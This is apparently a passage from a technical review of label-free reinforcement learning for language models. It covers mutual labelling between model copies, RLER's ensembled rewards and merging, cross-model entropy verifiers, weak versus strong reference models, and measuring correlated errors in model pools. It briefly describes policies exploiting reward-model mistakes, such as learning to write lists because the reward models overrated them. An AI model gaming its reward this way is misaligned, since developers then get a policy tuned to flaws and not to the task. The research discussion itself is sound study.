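The copies' votes still differed on 20.2% of questions at the end of training, but this overstates how far the copies had diverged. Even two votes from identical weights differ on some questions, since each vote uses only a dozen random responses, and single responses from the same untrained model agree with a κ of only 0.51 to 0.58. A fair baseline would be the agreement between two fresh votes from one trained model, but Yang and colleagues don't report it. TTRL's 100% agreement can't serve as that baseline because it compares a single vote with itself.

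Their theory implies that labelling each other should in fact pull copies together. Take one question, and let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the amounts by which each copy's probability of being right exceeds one half. While both are small,

$$\dot\delta_A = c\,\delta_B, \qquad \dot\delta_B = c\,\delta_A$$

where c is a positive constant and the dots mean rates of change. Adding the equations shows that $\delta_A + \delta_B$ grows, and subtracting them shows that $\delta_A - \delta_B$ shrinks. Copies that start at 52% and 49% both end up right, because their sum is above 100%.

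If each copy instead learns from its own vote, each deviation grows separately, so the copy at 52% becomes always right and the copy at 49% always wrong. Separate self-rewarding therefore produces more disagreement than mutual labelling, but much of it is between models that now consistently give different answers. Yuan and colleagues saw this in their pool of models from four developers after separate TTRL training.

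Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Copies of one model quickly reached high agreement during training, while partners from different families continued to disagree on more questions. The copies still scored higher than TTRL on average, so updating them separately seems to help somewhat even though they remain similar.

### Different questions for each copy

Copies should diverge more if they also learn from different questions. *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER). The main experiment uses two models, and a smaller test on arithmetic uses up to four.

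The members in Tan and colleagues' experiments are most likely copies of one model that diverge during training. Tan and colleagues don't state how the members differ at the start, but they name only one model for each experiment (Qwen2.5-Math-7B for competition mathematics and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for arithmetic) and merge the members' weights at the end.

RLER begins with a mixture vote. For each question, it averages the members' answer distributions and takes the most likely answer as the pseudo-label:

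$$\bar p_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j^{(k)}, \qquad \text{pseudo-label} = \arg\max_j \bar p_j$$

where $p_j^{(k)}$ is the probability that member k gives answer j and K is the number of members. Suppose the answer is 24. One member answers 24 with 40% probability and 6 with 50%, while the other answers 24 with 40% and 22 with 50%. Both would be wrong alone. In the mixture, 24 has 40% and the two wrong answers have 25% each, so the vote is right. If both members preferred 6, the mixture would be wrong too. Identical copies can't produce this kind of correction, so the benefit has to grow as training separates them.

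Next, RLER replaces the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a blend:

$$r_i = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ wins}] + \alpha\,\bar p_{\text{answer } i}$$

The first term is the hard reward and the second is the soft reward, which gives each answer its share of the mixture. α is the pool's confidence in the winning answer. Tan and colleagues estimate it from the answer's frequency and its token probabilities.

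In the earlier question about the divisors of 360, the wrong answer 6 beat the correct answer 24 by three responses to two, and a hard reward gave each correct response an advantage of −0.77. A purely soft reward gives each correct response an advantage of 0, because the correct answer's 25% share of the responses equals the average reward. Responses of 6 get a positive advantage under both rewards. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that, when the vote is wrong, soft rewards are closer to the true rewards than hard rewards are if the correct answer is at least as common as every other losing answer.

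The blend is much weaker than a purely soft reward here. If the confidence equals the winner's share of 37.5%, the correct responses get −0.69. When the responses contain only two different answers, GRPO's normalisation cancels the blend's effect, because it turns any two reward values into the same two advantages.

RLER then divides the questions among the members, a step Tan and colleagues call data sharding. Every member answers every question, but only one member trains on each question, using the whole pool's responses. This produced a larger gap between the accuracy of the vote and that of the average member than letting every member train on every question with part of the responses. With two members, each writes eight responses where a single policy would write 16, so the amount of sampling and updating stays about the same, although memory use doubles.

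A selection step removes some responses before the update. It keeps more of the responses that match the winning answer when confidence is high, and more of the other responses when their answers have little support. When the vote was wrong, this selection lowered the share of wrong rewards among the remaining responses from 65.5% to 50.5%.

### Merging the copies

After training, RLER combines its members into one model with TIES-Merging. For each member, this method calculates how far training moved every weight from the base model and discards the smallest changes. Where members moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total change and averages them. It then scales the result and adds it to the base weights.

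Merging works because the members share a base. It would not make sense for a Qwen model and a Llama model with different architectures. Merging also removes a practical disadvantage of pools, since the developer ends up with one model to run. According to Tan and colleagues, the merged model was more accurate and more stable as the amount of unlabelled data grew.

### RLER's results

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on synthetic arithmetic problems. The arithmetic problems combine whole numbers of two to six digits and are new, so the models can't have memorised them.

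| Training signal | Competition mathematics (7B) | Arithmetic (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 41.5 |
| Own vote | 33.0 | 57.4 |
| RLER, two models | 37.5 | 69.2 |
| RLER, four models | not tested | 71.5 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 93.2 |

Tan and colleagues report that, in relative terms, RLER does 13.6% better on the competition benchmarks than the best self-rewarding baseline and 3.6% worse than training with true answers. The differences are 4.5 and 1.4 points, respectively.

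Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, account for two-thirds of the gain. On MATH-500, RLER scores 2.5 points higher than the policy's own vote. RLER also preserves more of the model's ability to find a correct answer in several attempts. Before training, at least one of eight responses was correct on 54.8% of the questions. This share fell to 52.8% with RLER and to 47.1% with the policy's own vote.

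Agreement rewards fall only slightly short of labelled training on competition mathematics, but on arithmetic they finish 21.7 points behind it, even with four models. The arithmetic result is the better guide to how well the method replaces labels, because there was much more to gain there. Labelled training added 52 points on arithmetic and only 13 on competition mathematics.

An ablation on the arithmetic problems shows how much the pool contributed. Its full score matches the four-model version.

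| Source of the vote | Hard reward | Blended reward |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 57.4 | 63.2 |
| Pool | 67.6 | 69.6 |

Replacing one model's vote with the pool's adds 10.2 points with a hard reward and 6.4 with a blended one. The selection step then raises the score from 69.6 to 71.5. The pool therefore accounts for most of the gain, though its exact share depends on which component is added first. Removing the pool also lowered scores on the competition benchmarks more than removing any other component.

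None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of having models that make different mistakes. Sharding a pool's data also changes how many questions each model learns from and whose responses it trains on, and merging may improve accuracy by itself. A useful control would train two copies separately, each on its own votes, and then merge them. The revised ICML 2026 paper, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, keeps the pool, the blended reward and selection based on disagreement.

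### Different random seeds

Researchers have faced a similar choice with reward models, which learn to predict human ratings of a response. A policy can learn to exploit one reward model's mistakes, but several together should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model with different random seeds. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, made the policy less likely to exploit their mistakes.

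*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members each came from a separate pretraining run with its own seed. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the ensembles with separate pretraining generalised better.

This suggests that a model acquires many of its particular mistakes during pretraining, before anyone makes the copies. Even separate pretraining didn't solve the problem, because all members sometimes shared a flaw. For example, they overrated answers formatted as lists, so the policy learned to write lists. The size of the effect may not carry over to votes on final answers, because reward models give numerical scores. But the direction probably does, since a policy can exploit a shared mistake in either case. Few developers can use separately pretrained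 models as references, because a second pretraining run costs as much as the first.

### Different fine-tuning recipes

Fine-tuning copies of one base model on different subjects can give them different strengths. Yuan and colleagues trained a complementary pair together, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which both descend from Qwen2.5-7B. Each could supply good labels where the other was weak, which two copies that differed only in their random seeds could hardly do.

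Models with complementary skills can still make the same mistakes within a subject. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models with a common base gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, so they would be almost useless as checks on each other. That result covers only one pair on multiple-choice tests, and other training recipes may change a model more.

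## Reference models of different sizes

Most model families come in several sizes, so a developer may be able to find a reference that is more accurate than the policy, or cheaper to run, in the same family. Models of different sizes in a family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, and differ mainly in accuracy. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) trained base models of four sizes with true answers, and the MATH-500 scores ranged from 33.8 for the 0.5B model to 73.8 for the 7B. Size affects independence far less. By κ, Qwen2.5-3B is barely more independent of Qwen2.5-7B than a second sample from the 7B model is.

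Parameter count is a much worse guide to accuracy across families or generations. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.9 on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.8 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.8, so the smallest of the three would have been the most accurate reference.

### A 7B policy with a 3B reference

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of pairing models of different sizes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several sources of reward, including Qwen2.5-3B in two roles. The scores are averages over their seven benchmarks.

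| Source of the reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.4 |
| Own vote (TTRL) | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as a teacher | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, co-trained | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, co-trained | 58.2 |
| True answers | 57.9 |

The 3B teacher's weights almost certainly stayed the same. Yang and colleagues never call it frozen, but they contrast co-training with a "fixed teacher".

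The teacher averaged only 42.1, yet the policy trained on its labels finished 13.7 points higher. This is less surprising given that the policy started 8.3 points ahead of the teacher, the teacher's label is a vote over several responses, and the policy can only be rewarded for answers it already gives. Training on the weaker teacher's votes still scored 0.9 points higher than TTRL, which uses the policy's own votes. That lead may come more from stability than from better labels, since TTRL declined late in training on this model.

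Training the 3B model as well added another 1.6 points. The theory behind Co-RL suggests a reason. Suppose the policy gets a question right 80% of the time and the 3B model 40%. A fixed 3B model would keep voting for the wrong answer until the policy gave that answer too. If both models train, the 3B model can learn from the policy's correct votes, and both should end up right because their accuracies add up to more than 100%.

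The 3B model improved from 42.1 to 47.8 with the stronger 7B model as its reference, but it did about as well without it. It reached 47.3 using its own vote, 48.7 with a copy of itself and 48.5 with Llama-3.2-3B. These gaps are too small to rank the references, but if accuracy were all that mattered in a reference, the 7B model should have been clearly the best.

Llama-3.1-8B's small lead over the 3B partner doesn't isolate the effect of family, because the two models also differ in competence. Llama's starting average of 44.7 is lower than the policy's but higher than the 3B model's, although Llama isn't stronger than the 3B model on MATH-500.

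Yang and colleagues don't report a run with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which would help to separate family from competence. Llama-3.2-3B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-3B but weaker, with a starting average of 38.7. If the policy still scored above 57.4 with it, superior competence could not be the reason.

Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model with a starting average of 36.6, reached 40.3 when trained in a ring of three with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Trained on its own vote, it peaked at 38.8 before the run collapsed. When Qwen3-1.7B replaced Granite in the ring, it finished at 47.3, the same as with its own vote. Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.5 in that ring, the same as when paired with Llama alone.

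### Likelihood as a graded form of agreement

A vote treats a reference's second choice as no better than nonsense. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a finer measure. They take the policy's response and ask how probable each of its tokens is under another model, which they call the verifier. The version that scores a whole response is

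$$\text{CME}(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} -\log \pi_\phi(z_s \mid x, z_{<s}), \qquad r(y) = -\text{CME}(y)$$

Here x is the prompt, $z_1, \dots, z_S$ are the tokens the verifier's tokenizer produces from response y, and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability the verifier assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A response gets a high reward when the verifier assigns high probabilities to its tokens.

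Suppose the response is a one-token answer to the question about the divisors of 360, and the verifier gives 24 a probability of 60%, 6 a probability of 30% and 22 a probability of 1%. A vote would normally turn these into rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Cross-Model Entropy gives rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −4.61, so it penalizes 6 much less than 22.

In real training, the score covers all of the text, including the reasoning. This lets the method work on open-ended requests, which have no final answer to vote on. But a correct answer reached through unusual reasoning can then score lower than a wrong answer written in familiar prose.

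The main experiments use a version that rewards each token separately and compares the eight responses in a group position by position. Since the policy and the verifier may split words differently, Gorbett and Shirazi divide the verifier's log-probabilities among the policy's tokens by character count. If the policy writes "unhappiness" as "un" and "happiness" while the verifier has "unhappy" and "ness", then two-sevenths of the log-probability for "unhappy" goes to "un" and the rest to "happiness". They call this token-level version a heuristic, which seems fair because the fortieth token of one response often has little to do with the fortieth token of another.

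#### Eight verifiers for one policy

To find out whether the verifier's ability matters, Gorbett and Shirazi used the Qwen2.5-0.5B base model as the policy throughout and changed only the verifier. They tested eight verifiers, one of which had random weights. Three were Qwen2.5 models: the 0.5B base model, its instruction-tuned version and the 1.5B instruction-tuned model. The other four came from other families and had between 270 million and 4 billion parameters.

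The standard recipe trains on 5,000 prompts without human ratings. Two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compare answers to 805 test prompts, with a tie counting as half a win. The first row below shows the untrained policy for comparison.

| Verifier | Win rate against the untrained policy | Win rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 23.0 |
| Random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
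| Qwen2.5-0.5B (the policy's starting point) | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it (the largest) | 70.0 | 34.0 |

Win rates generally rose with the verifier's capability, though not strictly with its size. Among the real verifiers, the 270-million-parameter Gemma model gave the lowest win rates and the largest Gemma model gave the highest. The 1.5B Qwen verifier did no better than the smaller Qwen models.

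The second column of win rates is more useful. Against the untrained policy, even random weights appear to help, and a copy of the policy's starting point gains 13 points, compared with 20 for the best verifier. Against the instruction-tuned model, random weights add nothing, the copy adds about two points, and the best verifier adds 11.

The improvement from random weights has a precedent. Gorbett and Shirazi cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards substantially improved Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama or OLMo models. Good results for a Qwen policy with a weak reference, including those of Qwen2.5-7B with its 3B teacher, are therefore weaker evidence than the same results would be for a Llama policy.

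The test also doesn't separate size from family. The largest Qwen verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest Gemma verifier about 4 billion, and the Gemma model is also newer. A Qwen2.5 verifier with 3 or 7 billion parameters would have shown whether scaling within the family stops helping or whether the step to 1.5 billion was too small. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the test can't detect small differences between verifiers.

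A likelihood reward favours fluent, plausible text, and a small verifier may not detect false details in it. One of the trained 0.5B models correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, then added that it is the country's largest city and has more than three million people. Both additions are false, and Gorbett and Shirazi list the example as a loss.

### How weak a model can be

A reference only has to give the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. *Label-free steering* (2026) turns this into a bound. Let Δ be the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer, K the number of possible answers and G the number of samples in the vote. If Δ is positive, then

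$$\Pr[\text{wrong label}] \le (K-1)\, e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

Take a reference that is right 36% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over four wrong answers. Its lead is 20 points, and a vote over 256 samples is wrong at most 2.4% of the time. (At 64 samples the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, though the true error rate would be far lower.)

By this standard, a weak reference model can be usable if its mistakes are scattered, while a stronger one fails on the questions where it holds a firm misconception. The minimum therefore depends on the questions as much as on the model.

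Roy and colleagues report the clearest failure of a weak model. They trained base models from 0.5B to 7B, each on its own votes, and got these MATH-500 scores.

| Size | Before training | Own vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B | 3.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

Training without an answer key lowers the score by 0.2 points at 7B, but eliminates the entire gain from training at 0.5B. Early in training, the smallest model's samples often contained no correct answer, so the vote could only pick a wrong one.

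A low starting score is a bad way to spot this problem. The 1.5B model began at 3.8 on MATH-500 but gained almost 50 points from training on its own votes. It scored 55.3 on GSM8K before training, so it could already do some mathematics and probably just failed to present its MATH-500 answers in the expected form.

The reported GSM8K score for the collapsed 0.5B model looks wrong. It is 26.38, identical to the score before training, which is hard to believe for a model that gets nothing right on MATH-500. The collapse itself is consistent with the model's GPQA score, which also fell, from 28.8 to 7.6.

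Roy and colleagues found that the same 0.5B model coped with the two easiest of five difficulty levels but nearly collapsed when the training set included the four easiest. Their remedy, CuMa, starts with easy questions, adds generated ones of known difficulty, and ignores any question on which no two answers match. With CuMa, the model scored 32.8 on MATH-500, one point less than when it was trained with true answers.

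#### A weak policy with a better reference

The 0.5B model also learned from true answers, so wrong labels were what ruined it. A more accurate reference should have prevented at least some of the damage, but Roy and colleagues didn't try one.

No reference can help a policy that never produces a correct response. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, for example, the smaller models solved none of the graph puzzles in 16 attempts, so the experiments on those puzzles use only 7B and 8B models.

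Above that minimum, how accurate the labels must be depends on the policy. In the same study, researchers corrupted the labels for 0% to 90% of the training questions. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles got worse once at least half the labels were wrong. Qwen held up better on mathematics and science, which its pretraining covered well. The study attributes the difference to pretraining, because further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model behave more like Qwen.

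Respectable starting accuracy doesn't guarantee that training will help either. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 44.0% accuracy to 2.4% after training on its own majority vote. By then it answered 1 to nearly every question, which is correct for about 2.4% of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen3 model of the same size gained eight points from training on its own vote, so size and starting ability don't determine the outcome.

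#### Weak labels as rewards and as targets

How good the labels need to be depends on how the policy uses them. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) measures this in speech recognition, using transcripts from four teachers of different quality. When the student imitated the transcripts, each extra percentage point of word errors in them added 1.31 points to the student's error rate. When the transcripts served only as a GRPO reward, each extra point added 0.16.

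A likely reason is that imitation teaches the student every mistake in the label, whereas a reward can reinforce a mistake only if the student makes it too. The figure of 0.16 is probably too optimistic for mathematics, though, because a transcript with one wrong word is still mostly right, while a wrong final answer has nothing correct to reward.

Imitating first and then switching to GRPO gave an intermediate result of 0.56. With true transcripts, the same method gave the best result, so the initial imitation hurts only when the labels are bad.

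### Larger references and distillation

A larger reference is an obvious alternative to a risky weak one, but its first drawback is the extra compute. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so a 70B reference that generates as much text as a 7B policy needs about ten times the compute for sampling. If the reference is frozen, its majority votes on a fixed set of questions need to be computed only once. Cross-Model Entropy doesn't allow this, because it has to score every new response. Scoring takes only one pass per response and no text generation, but the verifier must stay in memory alongside the policy throughout training.

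The other drawback is that the method starts to become distillation. When the reference is fixed, the policy earns full reward by always giving the reference's majority answer, so it is trained to reproduce those answers. It still has to find its own reasoning, and what it learns on one question may carry over to others, which is how it can outperform the reference. But a developer with access to a much stronger model could instead train on that model's worked solutions, which contain far more information than a reward of 0 or 1.

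With Cross-Model Entropy the connection is exact, at least for the reward given by a response's total log-probability. Gorbett and Shirazi write its expected value as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = -H(\pi_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, H is its entropy, which is higher when its responses are more varied, and the last term measures how far its distribution of responses is from the verifier's. Raising the reward means moving toward the verifier. MiniLLM, a distillation method by Gu and colleagues (2024), minimises the same distance.

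The entropy term is also a worry, because the reward rises as the policy's responses become less varied. In the limit, the policy would write only the response to which the verifier assigns the highest probability. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge both risks and saw neither happen, but they didn't test long training runs. They also describe a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, but they set its strength to zero in the experiments.

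The developer of the strongest existing model has no larger or more capable model to use as a reference. It can use the model's own checkpoints, a rival of similar strength or something weaker. Weak references may limit a stronger policy. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to ease that limit by training a filter on some labelled questions to identify which of a weak teacher's answers are reliable enough to learn from.

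## How many references to use, how to weight them and how to test a pool

A developer who can't find one reference model that is both accurate and independent may try several at once. They then have to decide which votes produce each model's pseudo-label, how much each vote counts, and when another model is no longer worth adding.

### Whose votes decide the label

Co-RL gives each model one designated reference. RLCCF (Yuan et al.) pools the responses of all models, including the policy, into one vote. A developer could also pool the votes but exclude those of the policy being trained.

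Suppose four models each answer the question about the divisors of 360 sixteen times. Model A answers 6 fifteen times and the correct 24 once. Models B, C and D each answer 24 seven times and 6 once, and their other eight answers match no other model's. The table shows the label each model would get.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (B learns from A, C from B, D from C, A from D) | 24 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
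| Pooled vote | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Pooled vote without the model's own responses | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pooled vote weighted by consistency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the ring, A's mistake affects only B. The pooled vote corrects it, by 22 votes to 18. Leaving out each model's own responses stops A's wrong answers from counting towards its own label, but it also removes seven correct votes from the count for each of the other models, so 6 wins there by 17 to 15. Under that label, B's single answer of 6 gets an advantage of +3.87 and its seven correct answers each get −0.26.

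Excluding the policy's own votes is therefore safer only if the policy is the one that is wrong. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues trained the same pool with and without the policy's votes, so it is unclear whether that is the more common case.

### Weighting votes by consistency

The last row of the table uses RLCCF's rule. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest weighted count:

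$$\text{pseudo-label} = \arg\max_a\ \sum_{n} w_n\, c_n(a)$$

where $c_n(a)$ is the number of model n's responses that give the answer a, and the weight $w_n$ is the model's self-consistency, the share of its responses that give its most common answer. In the example, A's weight is 15/16 and the others' is 7/16. The answer 6 scores 15.4 and 24 scores 10.1, so one consistent model outvotes three that are right.

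Consistency counts twice in this rule, because a consistent model gives its favourite answer more often and each of those votes also has more weight. One model that gives the same wrong answer every time will outvote three models that favour the right answer, unless those three give the right answer in more than 58% of their responses. In a plain vote, they would need just over 33%.

Yuan and colleagues support the rule by comparing self-consistency with accuracy on MATH-500. The correlation was 0.99 for GLM-4-9B, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.97 for InternLM3-8B and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training with a weighted vote instead of a plain one raised the four models' average scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points and the score of their joint vote by 1.3 points.

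However, each of those correlations comes from a single model. They show that a model is more often right where it is more consistent, but the vote compares different models. A model could be more consistent than its partners on every question and still be less accurate. Correlations this close to 1 probably come from averages over groups of questions, which would hide individual questions where a model is consistent but wrong.

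The weights may also become less informative during training, because an agreement reward makes models more consistent whether or not their answers are right. If one of four models becomes fully consistent while the others stay at 40%, weighting by consistency gives it 45% of the vote, compared with 25% in an unweighted vote.

Weights based on measured accuracy make little difference to results, though they should be safer. When Liu weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, results on seven benchmarks changed by at most 1.1 points, and the largest change was a drop. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, accuracy weights raised one score from 72.0% to 72.2% and left the other three unchanged.

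### More models

Liu tested pools of two to six models, averaging over every possible pool of each size. Accuracy rose with each added model, from 0.41 to 0.73 on AIME-2024 and from 0.96 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Starting from pools of two makes the gains look larger, because a vote of two can hardly beat its average member.

Which models are in the pool can matter more than how many there are. Liu's four-model pool scored 0.70 on AIME-2024. Removing Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi-K2.5 lowered the score to 0.50, while removing Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 raised it to 0.77. The rise is only two questions out of 30, and part of it could come from ties, since four models can split two against two. On benchmarks where the models scored near the top, removing any one of them changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

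The nine-judge panel gives better evidence that an extra member can lower accuracy, because it judged 1,000 items. Removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6). Gemini's errors were strongly correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.60) and GPT-4o (0.52), so it mostly gave extra weight to mistakes already in the panel.

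Correlated errors also limit how much adding models can improve accuracy. If three models are each right 70% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and any that are wrong give the same wrong answer, Liu's formula puts their combined accuracy at 71.4%. An unlimited number of such models would reach only 72.8%.

#### Three models in a ring

Yang and colleagues ran Co-RL with three models by adding Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini or Granite-3.3-2B to their pair of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In a ring, adding a third model only changes which model each one learns from, without adding votes to any model's label.

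Adding a third model helped only slightly, if at all. Qwen2.5-3B did no better than when paired with Llama. Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.7 in the ring with Qwen3-1.7B, 0.8 points more than when paired with Qwen under Co-RL+. Phi-4-mini scored 52.6, which is 1.2 points more than the 51.4 it reached from its own votes, but about 0.9 points of that gain came from GPQA, where the difference was 13 questions.

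A ring might also stay diverse for longer than a pair. The equations for two copies that label each other extend to three models whose chances of being right start near 50%. All three end up right if their average chance is above 50%, and the differences among them shrink half as fast as in a pair. However, Yang and colleagues don't report how often the models in their rings agreed.

#### Paying for extra models only when needed

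Not every model in a larger pool has to answer every question. Liu first asked two models and brought in the other two only when the first two disagreed. This matched the four-model vote on all five benchmarks tested, using an average of 2.2 responses per question on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME-2024 instead of four. The saving is smallest on hard questions, which a developer would most want to train on.

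### The effective number of votes

The effective number of independent votes expresses a pool's redundancy as a single figure. Suppose k votes each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k−1)φ)/k, whereas n independent votes would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average error correlation over all pairs. This is the same quantity as ρ. As k grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\phi$ and can't exceed it.

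*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven families, mainly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' average error correlation was 0.391, so the paper estimates that the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would provide 1.96, and no number of similar judges could provide more than 2.6. When the nine judges reasoned step by step, as reference models normally do, the panel's equivalent fell to 1.94 votes.

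Mixing families helped little. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the figure to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Hossain and colleagues found somewhat more independence in a panel of ten open-weight judges, which was equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Two of the judges were Qwen models that differed only in their training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

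Some of this correlation comes from the tasks. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and a judge counts as wrong whenever it differs from the majority of 100 human annotators. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes.

The figure also doesn't measure how accurate the models are or whether their wrong answers match, and both matter for a reward. A pool of inaccurate models that fail in unrelated ways gets an excellent score.

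### The case for one strong model

A developer could also spend the whole budget on the best reference available. The nine-judge panel matched its best member on one of the three sentence datasets and did worse on the other two, scoring 77.7% against the best member's 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%.

The same thing happened in Yang and colleagues' equal-budget tests. After separate training, eight votes from Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0, and replacing four of them with votes from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score to 69.7. After Co-RL, the Qwen-only pool scored 73.0 and the mixed pool 72.3. Llama was about ten points weaker than Qwen in both cases.

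*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about systems in which one model combines several draft answers into one. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), Li and colleagues showed that taking all the drafts from the single best model often works better than mixing models, and that mixing helps only when the models are similar in quality.

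Liu appears to find the opposite. On AIME-2024, 32 samples from Qwen3-235B reached 43.3%, while one answer from each of four models reached 70%. But Qwen3-235B was one of the two models whose removal improved the pool, so the comparison did not test the best model available.

#### The co-failure ceiling

Chen measured how much any combination of models could gain. If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, the pool's oracle accuracy is 1 − β, and neither a vote nor a program that chooses which model to ask can do better. The most that a pool can add to its best member is

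$$(1-\beta) - a_{\text{best}}$$

Chen's β is at least as large as the shared-error floor, because it also counts questions on which the models give different wrong answers.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, which gives a β of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). That is about 2.5 times the 2.1% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

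Faulty answer keys could explain some of that excess, because a wrong key makes every model fail the same question. Chen's results had already changed once because an earlier grader had mis-scored one model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 points.

The point about pairwise correlation doesn't depend on these data. The two pools below each answer four questions, and the table lists the models that get each question wrong.

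| Question | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every error correlation is 0. But β is 25% in the first pool and 0 in the second. If models that are wrong on the same question give the same wrong answer, the first pool's vote is right on three questions and the second pool's on one. The second pool has the higher ceiling but the worse vote, so β can't replace a direct count of the votes either.

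Getting close to the ceiling is hard. In a smaller test with 15 models, the best one scored 92.3%, and the ceiling, a perfect choice of model for each question, was 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that predict which model to ask. The most successful gained 9% of the difference between those two scores, and the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

#### What carries over to a training reward

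The ceiling applies directly to pseudo-labels, because a vote can't choose a correct answer that no reference gave. This ceiling is low for small models. At least one of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini was right on only 53% of the MATH problems, so at least 47% of the labels from a vote between them would be wrong.

The ceiling doesn't apply to the policy itself, which can outperform its references, as Qwen2.5-7B did with its 3B teacher.

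The advice to sample the best model repeatedly depends on whether that model is an outside model or the policy. If it is an outside model, the advice probably holds, and adding much weaker references would make the labels worse. If it is the policy, sampling it repeatedly is self-rewarding and risks reinforcing the policy's own mistakes. Li and colleagues and Chen did not have to consider this risk, because combining answers at test time creates no such feedback loop.

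Finding out which model is best also requires labels. Of nine judges, Qwen3-32B was the best on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another with the same task. If the candidates are about equally good, the evidence favours mixing them. Chen found that a diverse pool beat repeated samples from one model when their quality was matched.

### Testing a pool before training

A few hundred labelled questions are enough for a useful test:

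1. Choose questions with the same subject, difficulty and answer format as the training set.
2. Have each candidate and the policy answer them as they would in training, with the same number of samples and the same temperature.
3. Calculate each model's accuracy, the error correlation of each pair and how often each pair gives the same wrong answer, including pairs with the policy.
4. Check by hand every question on which the whole pool gives the same supposedly wrong answer, since the key may be at fault.
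5. Run the actual vote for each pool, and use Liu's formula to predict the results of pools that would be too expensive to run.
6. Score the policy's responses with the pool's labels and with the true answers, which gives the reward accuracy.
7. Compare pools that cost the same.

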